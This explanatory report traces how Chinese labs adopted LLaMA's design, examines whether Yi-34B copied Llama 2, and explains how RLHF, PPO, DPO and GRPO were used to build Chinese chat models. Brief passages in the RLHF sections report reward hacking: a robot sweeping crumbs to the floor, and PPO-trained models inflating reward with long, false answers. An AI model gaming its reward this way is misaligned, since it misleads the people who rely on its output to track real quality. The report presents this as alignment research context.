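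Alibaba openly based the design of its first Qwen models on LLaMA. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Qwen Technical Report* that "we have adopted the recent open-source approach of training large language models, LLaMA". They listed five modifications, but LLaMA already had four of them: rotary positions, SwiGLU, RMSNorm in the pre-normalisation order, and separate token tables at the two ends of the network. The fifth is a small change that adds a learned constant to each query, key and value, and is meant to help with texts longer than those in training. The idea came from Jianlin Su, the Chinese inventor of rotary positions. Alibaba also calculated part of the rotary step at higher precision.

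Alibaba changed the tokenizer much more. It started from a vocabulary OpenAI published and added Chinese and other words, for a total of about 152,000 entries. It also added several techniques for handling long texts after training, such as limiting how much of the earlier text some layers can use.

Baichuan's second generation, also from 2023, has a similar relationship to LLaMA. Yang and colleagues built a vocabulary of 125,696 entries, which encodes the same text in about half as many tokens as Llama 2's, and added two techniques to keep training stable. Their larger model uses a different method, ALiBi, to mark word positions. The rest of the design is close to the one in Touvron, Lavril and colleagues' *LLaMA* (2023).

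| Model | Numbers per token | Heads | Layers | Peak learning rate | Vocabulary | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 0.0003 | 32,000 | 1.0 trillion |
| Qwen 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 0.0003 | 152,000 | 2.4 trillion |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 0.0002 | 125,696 | 2.6 trillion |
| LLaMA 13B | 5,120 | 40 | 40 | 0.0003 | 32,000 | 1.0 trillion |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 40 | 40 | 0.0003 | 152,000 | 3.0 trillion |
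| Baichuan 2 13B | 5,120 | 40 | 40 | 0.00015 | 125,696 | 2.6 trillion |

The matching dimensions predate LLaMA. OpenAI published the same width, heads and layers for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 in 2020, and almost the same for a 13-billion one. The learning rate is better evidence of Meta's influence. Meta trained LLaMA with a learning rate more than twice as high as GPT-3's at these sizes, and with twice as many tokens before each adjustment to the weights. Qwen matches LLaMA on both. The caption on Alibaba's table of settings is also word for word the same as Meta's.

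DeepSeek's first general language model, from late 2023, also largely followed LLaMA's design, as did Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI.

### What the design was worth

A lab that copied LLaMA's design still paid for its own pretraining, but it took less risk. A learning rate that is too high can ruin a run, and one that is too low wastes weeks of computing. Touvron and colleagues published their settings with the error curves of four complete runs, so a lab planning a model of 7 or 13 billion parameters could start from settings that had already worked. Zhipu had no such guide when it struggled to train GLM-130B in 2022. Baichuan, however, lowered Meta's learning rate and first trained a series of small models to predict how well its large ones would do.

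A lab that copied LLaMA's design could also run its model on the fast code programmers had written for LLaMA, with little change. Yang and colleagues found in early tests that using rotary or ALiBi position encodings made little difference to quality, but they noted that most open models used rotary encodings and that the fastest attention code worked better with them. A lab that chose a different design could make its model slower without making it better.

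LLaMA's results may have mattered more than its weights or its design. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth the size, and Meta had trained it entirely on public data. Earlier work at DeepMind had recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens to make the best use of a fixed budget. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. Training a small model for that long is inefficient, but the finished model costs less to run than a larger one. A start-up with a thousand chips could train a model this way. Baichuan, which had 1,024, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens and found that its smaller model was still improving.

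Meta's data was much less useful in China. Two thirds of it was English web text, and the Wikipedia portion covered 20 languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script. Chinese developers had to collect and clean their own Chinese text.

### Did China's labs depend on Meta?

Stanford HAI describes an early reliance on Llama that soon ended, but the two examples it links to relied on Llama in very different ways. Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca used Llama's weights, while Yi-34B used only its architecture.

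Chinese developers relied on Llama's weights for well under a year. In Alibaba's tests from the autumn of 2023, Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model scored 72.1 on C-Eval, while the largest Llama 2, five times its size, scored 50.1. Llama 2 was still slightly ahead in English, with 69.8 to Qwen's 66.3 on MMLU. After that, a company that wanted a Chinese-speaking model had little reason to start from Llama, although some still did.

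Some critics go further and claim that Meta's openness started China's language-model industry. The timing fits, since Qwen and Baichuan both appeared within months of LLaMA, and Yang and colleagues wrote that its release had "significantly benefited" researchers. The usual reply is that the design was already public, and Meta's own paper supports this. Touvron and colleagues say they took pre-normalisation from GPT-3, SwiGLU from Google's PaLM and rotary positions from EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu had also trained language models before LLaMA came out.

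The reply is right about the parts, but the parts alone had not produced a good open model. Touvron and colleagues listed four earlier models trained on public data, including Zhipu's GLM-130B, and said none could compete with the best closed models. GLM-130B had ten times as many parameters as LLaMA-13B but was trained on less than half as much text. Meta showed publicly that longer training improved results. DeepMind had already published much of the case for using more data, and other American and Middle Eastern developers released decent open models later in 2023, so Chinese labs would probably have reached the same result without Meta. Meta seems to have saved them months of trial and error, which is valuable when labs are racing each other but a much smaller contribution than founding an industry.

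Cheung calls Meta's licence restrictions on military use "paper tigers", because Meta has no practical way to enforce them on the Chinese military, and argues for stronger oversight of open models. Meta told Reuters that such use was unauthorised and, in a statement quoted by GZERO Media, called one outdated version of Llama "irrelevant" compared with China's own investment in AI. That description seems fair for ChatBIT. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", given how closely Chinese and American scientists work together.

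Days after the ChatBIT story, Meta's Nick Clegg argued that open American models should become the global standard before Chinese ones did, as Fortune (2024) reported. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's other defence, because if open models are important enough to shape the world's technology, a rival's free use of them is important too. But Clegg was right to worry about Chinese competition. By September 2025, Qwen had passed Llama in total downloads on Hugging Face.

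No leading Chinese model of 2026 is known to descend from Llama's weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all report pretraining their own base models. DeepSeek's design also makes descent very unlikely. When DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, no Llama model had mixture-of-experts layers or compressed attention, so Meta had published no weight matrices of the right shape to start from. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses the same design as DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba's dense Qwen models still look a lot like Llama, so the evidence that they don't descend from it is mainly Alibaba's own account of how it trained them.

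## Was Yi-34B a copy of Llama 2?

Yi-34B, which the Beijing start-up 01.AI released in November 2023, used Llama 2's architecture but almost certainly none of its weights. 01.AI did not credit Llama at first, which led to the best-known accusation that a Chinese company had passed off an American model as its own.

### Two renamed tensors

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023. By the time the company launched Yi on 6 November, it was worth more than $1 billion, according to *Kaifu Lee’s 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says* (Liao, 2023). Yi-34B soon topped a ranking of open models.

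Within days, Eric Hartford, a researcher at Convai who posts as ehartford, left a message on the model's Hugging Face page. Hartford thanked the developers for an "excellent model" and asked for a small change. Hartford wrote that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture, except that two tensors had different names.

A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a list or a matrix. Yi-34B's weight file contains 543 named tensors. The two renamed tensors in each layer hold the scaling factors for its normalisation steps. Llama's code calls them "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm", and 01.AI had called them "ln1" and "ln2". Each holds 7,168 numbers. With two in each of 60 layers, the renaming covered 860,160 numbers, or about one in 40,000 of the model's total.

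A program that runs the model uses each tensor's label only to find it, then does arithmetic with the contents. Suppose a normalisation step receives the numbers 3 and 4. It divides them by their root mean square, 3.54, to get 0.85 and 1.13, then multiplies these by the scaling factors stored in the tensor. If those factors are 2 and 0.5, the results are 1.70 and 0.57 under either name.

But a program written for Llama looks for "input_layernorm". Without that label, the program either stops with an error or fills in default values and writes worse text. Every developer of a Llama tool would have had to add an exception for Yi. ExLlama's developer had already got Yi working with little more than a rule for translating the two names. Another user, chargoddard, posted *Yi-34B-Llama*, a copy of the model with Llama's names restored, and standard Llama code could load it. This is good evidence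 that Hartford was right about the architecture.

On 14 November Richard Lin, 01.AI's open-source director, apologised in the thread and agreed to change the names back. Lin explained that the team had renamed parts of the code during training experiments and "kinda dropped the ball" before the release.

By then the story had reached the Chinese press. 01.AI told Chinese outlets that Yi drew on the industry's best public results and that its design followed the proven structure of GPT, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s AI large language model Yi used Meta’s Llama architecture* (2023). One participant in the Hugging Face thread described widespread criticism in Chinese media that week, much of it from people who thought the company had tried to get round Meta's licence. The next day 01.AI gave the South China Morning Post a slightly different explanation, reported in *Chinese tech unicorn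 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. The company said it had renamed the tensors to "fully test" the Llama model and had not meant to hide where Yi came from.

In the New York Times article *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist*, published on 21 February 2024, Mozur, Liu and Metz (2024) wrote that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology and trained its system with new data "to make it more powerful". Most readers would take this to mean that 01.AI had downloaded Llama and trained it further, as the Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca team did. Lee wrote to the reporters that Yi was built on LLaMA "like most other A.I. companies", but that 01.AI had trained it from scratch with its own data and algorithms, which would mean it had not used Llama's weights.

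The article treated 01.AI as typical of a country that relied "almost entirely" on American systems. But it also said Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and a start-up linked to Tsinghua University were building their own models from scratch, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

01.AI published a technical report about two weeks later, and EleutherAI then published a rebuttal of the Times. EleutherAI argued that the reporters had misread the Hugging Face thread, which was a routine compatibility request. EleutherAI had run into the same compatibility problem with many of its own early releases. It called the reporters' mistake "completely understandable", since following the thread takes a lot of technical background.

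### Could Llama's weights be inside Yi-34B?

The models' published dimensions allow a simple test. The *Yi* technical report (Young, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the dimensions of 01.AI's two original models. Touvron and colleagues published those of the first LLaMA, and the configuration files of Meta's later models list theirs.

| Model | Numbers per token | Layers | Query heads | Key-value heads | Vocabulary |
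|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32,000 |
| LLaMA 13B and Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 32,000 |
| LLaMA 33B | 6,656 | 60 | 52 | 52 | 32,000 |
| Code Llama 34B | 8,192 | 48 | 64 | 8 | 32,000 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 80 | 64 | 64 | 32,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 64 | 8 | 32,000 |
| Yi-6B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 4 | 64,000 |
| Yi-34B | 7,168 | 60 | 56 | 8 | 64,000 |

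Meta trained a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 but never released it. We know its dimensions from Code Llama 34B, a programming model from August 2023 that Meta trained starting from the same weights.

The first column, the number of values that represent each token, matters most because every learned tensor in these models, including the lists of scaling factors, has that number as one of its dimensions. The matrix that produces queries, for example, is 7,168 by 7,168 in Yi-34B and 8,192 by 8,192 in Llama 2 70B, so a program can't load one in place of the other. No Llama model used 7,168 values per token, so 01.AI could not have loaded any Llama tensor into Yi-34B unchanged.

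Yi-34B's different dimensions don't by themselves rule out copying, because 01.AI could, in principle, have enlarged a Llama model and then trained it further. Google researchers had published a method for widening a trained network in 2015. The closest candidate is LLaMA 33B, which has 60 layers, like Yi-34B, and attention heads of the same size, 128 numbers each. Someone could have added four heads to each layer and 512 numbers to each token's vector, built new token tables for the larger vocabulary, and carried on training. 01.AI later enlarged one of its own models, making Yi-9B by copying 16 of the middle layers of Yi-6B, which took the network from 32 layers to 48. Before any further training, the larger model scored 63.0 on MMLU, a test of exam questions in English, compared with 63.2 for the original.

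The test is much weaker for Yi-6B. It has the same width, number of layers and number of query heads as Llama 2 7B, and most of its matrices have the same shapes. The main differences are the token tables and the smaller number of key-value heads, and developers know ways to convert both. Dimensions alone therefore can't settle whether Yi-6B was a copy.

Other evidence suggests that Yi-34B was trained from scratch. *The Fine Line* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested copies of Yi-34B and five other models saved at different points in pretraining. Scores on common-sense tests rose quickly over roughly the first 300 billion tokens and then levelled off. A model that started from Llama's weights would probably have begun much nearer its final level. The evidence isn't fully independent, because three names appear on both this paper's author list and 01.AI's, and the saved copies presumably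 came from the company.

A company spending as much on training as 01.AI also had little to gain from starting with an awkwardly enlarged LLaMA 33B, which Meta did not license for commercial use. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training that 01.AI describes took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, three quarters of what Llama 2 70B needed. Liao reported that the company had run up debts of tens of millions of dollars, partly from training models. Outsiders can check whether Yi-34B was built on LLaMA, since both sets of weights are public and fingerprinting methods such as HuRef, which *ImF* (2025) describes, can identify a model's base from its parameters.

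### What 01.AI did itself

01.AI's main contribution was its training data. Young and colleagues assumed that a standard architecture would perform well if the training text was good enough, and put most of their effort into the text. They started with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed far more of them than earlier projects had.

The team used simple rules to remove pages with blocked words, garbled text or too many repeated lines. Four trained models then scored the remaining pages for unnatural text, Wikipedia-like quality, incoherence and toxic content. The team found the Chinese part of the archive especially hard to clean because it had a higher share of pornography and gambling, which simple rules often missed. They also grouped pages by meaning, discarded the poor groups, and removed duplicate documents and passages. This left 3.1 trillion tokens of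 Chinese and English, compared with Llama 2's two trillion, and the extra data helped make up for Yi's smaller size.

01.AI trained the chat version on fewer than 10,000 example conversations, and its engineers checked every one. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 examples, or 19,200 in all, so it used each conversation about twice. In early tests, this small set gave better results than several hundred thousand examples from public collections.

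The base model scored 81.4 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and 76.3 on MMLU. Llama 2 70B, which had twice as many parameters, scored about 31 points lower on C-Eval and 7 points lower on MMLU. The two models share an architecture, so these gaps are mostly due to the training text.

Young and colleagues state that they based Yi's code on LLaMA's implementation, and they list their changes. They used grouped key-value heads even in the small model, while Meta had used them only in its larger ones, and adjusted the rotary position method to handle texts of up to 200,000 tokens. The two models' peak learning rates, 0.0003 and 0.00015, match those Meta had used at similar sizes.

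The report credits other Meta research that the press never noticed. Facebook researchers wrote CCNet, the software 01.AI used to identify languages and score text at the start of its pipeline. The adjustment to rotary positions came from a Meta paper on long texts. LIMA, a project by Meta and several universities, had shown that a thousand carefully chosen examples could produce a good chat model. 01.AI followed its approach and adapted its style of answer. These recipes probably contributed more to Yi than the two tensors, though 01.AI still had to build the data set and train the model.

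### Did Meta's licence cover the architecture?

Hartford's request started a second argument, about whether 01.AI could legally adopt Llama's names. A user called JosephusCheung argued that it couldn't. Llama 2's licence covers "machine-learning model code" and "inference-enabling code" as well as weights. If 01.AI officially ran Yi on Llama's code, it would be using material that Meta barred anyone from using to improve a language model not derived from Llama 2. By this reasoning, Yi was either in breach of the licence or a derivative of Llama. If it was a derivative, Meta's rule about 700 million monthly users would apply to it, and people who modified Yi would own their modifications, despite 01.AI's claim to own the models and all related rights.

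Hartford replied that the licence applied to the trained weights and not to an openly published design. Hartford pointed out that many programs accept the same commands as OpenAI's service without being subject to OpenAI's terms. A Hugging Face developer added that the company's own Llama code, which most people use to run these models, was not under Meta's licence. Hugging Face had made sure of that when it added Llama to its software library. Its version is available under the permissive Apache licence and, according to its header, started from EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX code.

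JosephusCheung was right that the licence covers code, but its definition includes only what Meta distributed through its own download page, which leaves out Hugging Face's version. It is also a stretch to say that running a finished model "improves" it. On the wording alone, 01.AI could safely restore Llama's names.

Yi's technical report does not specify whether 01.AI based its code on Meta's implementation or on Hugging Face's. If 01.AI trained Yi with code from Meta's Llama 2 release, the ban on improving other models might have applied. When the Times asked for comment, Meta did not pursue the issue and referred the reporters to Nick Clegg's argument that sharing its models helped to spread its values and standards.

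01.AI changed the names, and Yi's configuration file now declares a Llama architecture. In *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, JosephusCheung asked whether this made Yi a derivative, and was told that using the architecture explicitly "does not imply" that it was. 01.AI later put Yi-34B under the Apache licence too, so people who modify the model no longer have much reason to care about the company's ownership claim.

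### Copying and credit

01.AI did copy Llama's design, as Alibaba and Baichuan had, though most parts of that design came from other organisations. Hartford, whose post had started the affair, saw nothing odd in this and told the South China Morning Post that open-source developers often share code and ideas. EleutherAI concludes that Yi is no more "built on" Llama 2 than on unreleased models such as Google's PaLM. That goes a little too far, because 01.AI could read about PaLM but could not base its code on it.

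The complaint about credit is stronger. Alibaba had credited LLaMA in its Qwen report six weeks before Yi's launch, and 01.AI could have done the same in a sentence. When Chinese reporters asked, 01.AI named GPT, an answer that applied to nearly every language model and so gave them little information. An anonymous entrepreneur in Hangzhou, speaking to the South China Morning Post, compared proper attribution to citing a research paper.

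It is less clear whether 01.AI meant to deceive anyone, but carelessness about credit seems likelier than a cover-up. Its second explanation is odd, since a new label can't test anything about a model. The first is more plausible, because "ln1" is a generic name that would suit experiments with different kinds of normalisation, and engineers often forget to tidy up such things. It would also have been a very poor disguise, because 01.AI left Llama's other tensor names in place and published the code. The company later thanked the Llama community for reducing the work of building a model from scratch.

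By 2025, 01.AI was openly building its business on another company's models. *彭博社对话李开复* (2025), 01.AI's account of Lee's interview with Bloomberg, describes a platform for businesses that runs on DeepSeek's models. Lee compared DeepSeek to the core of Windows and 01.AI's product to the rest of the operating system.

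## How did reinforcement learning from human feedback reach Chinese chat models?

In 2023 Alibaba and Baichuan used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn their base models into chatbots. OpenAI and DeepMind had developed the method as safety research and described it in public papers. Chinese developers have since replaced much of the method, partly with an algorithm from DeepSeek that American researchers have also adopted.

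### Why OpenAI and DeepMind developed it

Reinforcement learning needs a rule that decides the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A simple rule can backfire. A robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no crumbs on the table can earn them by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, connected this problem with a wider worry that AI systems' objectives would not match human values.

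They had the computer learn the rule from people's choices. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that showed better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and a second one learned to act in ways that the first would score highly. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The contractors had to keep comparing clips throughout training, or the robot could exploit flaws in the first network's scoring.

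OpenAI then applied the method to language. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries, but most of it remained after the team corrected for length. The team did the work partly out of concern about the long-term misalignment of AI. A made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous.

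OpenAI's alignment team extended the method to general requests in InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from helping the user. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 responded with more story assignments, which is a plausible way for a web page to continue.

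Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They also saw RLHF as a building block for controlling systems more capable than people, though they acknowledged that their experiments did not directly address the problems specific to such systems. They wanted a method with little "alignment tax", their term for a loss of performance on other tasks, because developers might not adopt one that made their models worse.

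### The three stages

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a language model modified to produce a single score instead of text. If it gives answers $A$ and $B$ the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is

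$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

Suppose the prompt asks about Zou Kai, a Chinese gymnast. One answer is short and correct, and the other is longer but gets his birth date and home town wrong. The reward model scores the correct answer 0.2 and the wrong one 1.0, so it predicts a 31% chance that a person will prefer the correct one. If the person does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training then raises the correct answer's score and lowers the other's. If they reach 1.1 and 0.3, the predicted chance rises to 69% and the loss falls to 0.37.

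In the third stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. OpenAI did not simply maximise the score. It subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first stage:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the same probability for the first-stage model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the model in training is 1,000 times as likely to give an answer as the first-stage model, the logarithm is 6.9. With a $\beta$ of 0.04, an answer that scores 1.0 has a score of 0.72 after the penalty. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, its score falls to −0.38, and the model learns to avoid it.

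Stiennon and colleagues took the penalty from earlier research on dialogue and gave two reasons for it. It discourages the model from writing the same kind of answer every time. It also keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, since the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text may be meaningless.

The algorithm that adjusts the model is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. It needs another network, called the critic or value model, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in an answer. The difference between the actual and the expected result is the advantage, $A$. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but in small steps. For each token it maximises

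$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps that ratio within $\epsilon$ of 1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and a good token has a probability of 20%, the model gains nothing in that round from raising it above 22%. Large steps can ruin a model that was working well.

PPO therefore uses four models at once: the model being trained, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the critic. OpenAI also mixed in some pretraining text, because the model otherwise got worse at tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. This reduced much of that decline, known as the alignment tax, but did not eliminate it.

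OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. Contractors whose rankings OpenAI had not used in training had similar preferences. The small InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following instructions, though it didn't contain more knowledge, and its answers were slightly less truthful than those of a plain GPT-3 of the same size.

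A lab that already had a base model needed little additional computation. According to figures from Ouyang and colleagues, the supervised and reinforcement learning runs for the largest InstructGPT model together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. The main obstacles for a Chinese lab were collecting its own human comparisons of model responses and getting PPO to work.

### Getting PPO to work

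OpenAI published InstructGPT's formulas and main settings but not its training code. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, with several co-authors from ByteDance, worked through the practical details in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) and released their own code. They wrote that the cost of trial and error made researchers reluctant to attempt RLHF. Their Chinese-language experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model derived from Llama's weights.

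With a plain version of PPO, the reward rose steadily and the training curves looked healthy, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. The model had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly, and its answers had become longer and more predictable. The Zou Kai comparison comes from the team's test data, although the scores above are invented. The team's reward model scored the long, false biography much higher than the short, correct one.

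Zheng and colleagues tested the many small adjustments other researchers had proposed for PPO. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was critical. Anthropic had used a coefficient of only 0.001 and seen little effect, but the Fudan team needed 0.05 to keep long runs stable. Skipping supervised fine-tuning ruined the model. Training the critic for a while before the main run helped. The team also advised other labs to track the length and predictability of the answers and the distance from the starting model, because the reward was a poor guide to progress.

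Their improved version, PPO-max, had its clearest success on harmful requests in English, where people preferred its answers 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. On ordinary English requests, people preferred PPO-max 44% of the time and the supervised model 30%. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the Chinese model lost to ChatGPT on 29% of harmful requests, down from 37% before RLHF. The team released the code along with reward models for Chinese and English, so another lab could start from a working system.

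### Qwen and Baichuan 2

Bai and colleagues at Alibaba wrote that they aligned Qwen with human preferences "following the approaches of" Ouyang, Christiano and their co-authors. They ran PPO with the same four-model setup as OpenAI and set the penalty coefficient to 0.04. They trained the critic alone for the first 50 steps, much as the Fudan team recommended, and had the model write two answers to each prompt. Alibaba sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags so that the comparisons covered a wide range of requests. It pretrained the reward model on a large, rougher set of comparisons, an idea from Anthropic, and then trained it on carefully labelled ones.

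The Qwen Technical Report also adopted OpenAI's term "alignment tax", meaning the abilities a model loses during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's remedy of mixing in pretraining text. In Qwen's tests, the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its earlier version, was enough on its own to protect common sense and reading comprehension, but not mathematics and code.

Alibaba tested whether RLHF had helped by writing 300 instructions in Chinese, covering knowledge, writing, code and mathematics, and having three people rank the models' answers to each. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen with RLHF did clearly better than the version with only supervised fine-tuning, though not as well as GPT-4. The test was small and Alibaba ran it on its own model, but the result agrees with OpenAI's. The method evidently worked in Chinese, although OpenAI had developed it on data that was more than 96%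 English.

Baichuan followed InstructGPT just as closely. Yang and colleagues used its loss function for their reward model and ran PPO with four models, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and a penalty coefficient that fell from 0.2 to 0.005 during training. The coefficient started at five times Alibaba's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards.

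Yang and colleagues also reported how often their reward model agreed with people, according to how much better the people thought one answer was.

| How people judged the better answer | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 54.5% |
| Negligibly better | 61.1% |
| Slightly better | 70.2% |
| Better | 77.8% |
| Significantly better | 81.5% |

The reward model did little better than chance when people were unsure, and even when the difference between responses was large, it was wrong almost one time in five. Other labs had similar trouble. OpenAI's reward models matched the choices of the contractors who had trained them 72% of the time, and Alibaba's was right on 75% of one set of Alibaba's own comparisons. These tests used different data, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Some of the errors also reflect disagreement among people, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with each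 other only 73% of the time.

Neither company could borrow human preferences as easily as the method. Baichuan found that comparisons between other developers' answers did not make its reward model more accurate, so it used only answers from its own models. Zheng and colleagues, however, reported that their reward models worked well with other language models. Baichuan also had to decide what its chatbot should refuse to do. Ten security experts led 50 outsourced workers, who wrote 200,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

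RLHF trains a model to give answers that its raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to human values in general. A Chinese company that adopts the method can apply its own rules, or its government's. On Baichuan's safety test, its 13-billion-parameter chatbot and Meta's Llama 2 of the same size scored within about a point of each other in six categories, including discrimination and privacy. In the seventh, "sensitive topics", Baichuan's model scored 87% and Meta's 53%. Differences between the countries probably explain only part of this gap, because ChatGLM2, a Chinese model from Zhipu, scored 62%, and only Baichuan's model was trained to Baichuan's standards.

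### A chatbot with little or no RLHF

Not every Chinese developer thought RLHF was necessary. 01.AI's technical report, *Yi*, describes only supervised fine-tuning on a small set of hand-checked conversations for the first Yi chat models. 01.AI had built software that could run PPO, so it may have experimented with RLHF on these models without reporting it.

Yi's chatbot still did well. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, Yi-34B-Chat was rated 1,110 in December 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo was rated 1,117, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot, which Meta had trained with extensive RLHF, was rated 1,077. The gap between Yi and Llama means a user would prefer Yi's answer about 55% of the time. Yi started from a stronger base model, so RLHF may have helped Meta. But the ratings suggest that in 2023 a good base model and a few thousand excellent examples were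 enough to produce a competitive chatbot.

### Removing the reward model and the critic

PPO's four models use a lot of memory and are hard to keep stable, so researchers looked for ways to do without some of them. In May 2023, a Stanford team published the first widely used alternative. *Direct Preference Optimization* introduced DPO, which learns from the same human comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

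DPO starts from the third stage of RLHF. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the model that best balances the reward against the penalty has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting point, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

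$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is practically impossible to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, and the reward-model loss uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that depends only on the language model and its starting point:

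$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the correct answer about Zou Kai three times as likely as before and the false one a third as likely, the loss falls to 0.59 with a $\beta$ of 0.1. The developer needs only two models and can train on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

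The Stanford team found that DPO worked as well as PPO or better with almost no tuning, although they left open how well it would handle unfamiliar prompts. Within months, Yang and colleagues at Baichuan were using it to fix specific safety weaknesses for which they had few labelled examples. They then ran PPO with a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek removed the critic instead. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a modified form of PPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

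$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times, and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct solutions more likely. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

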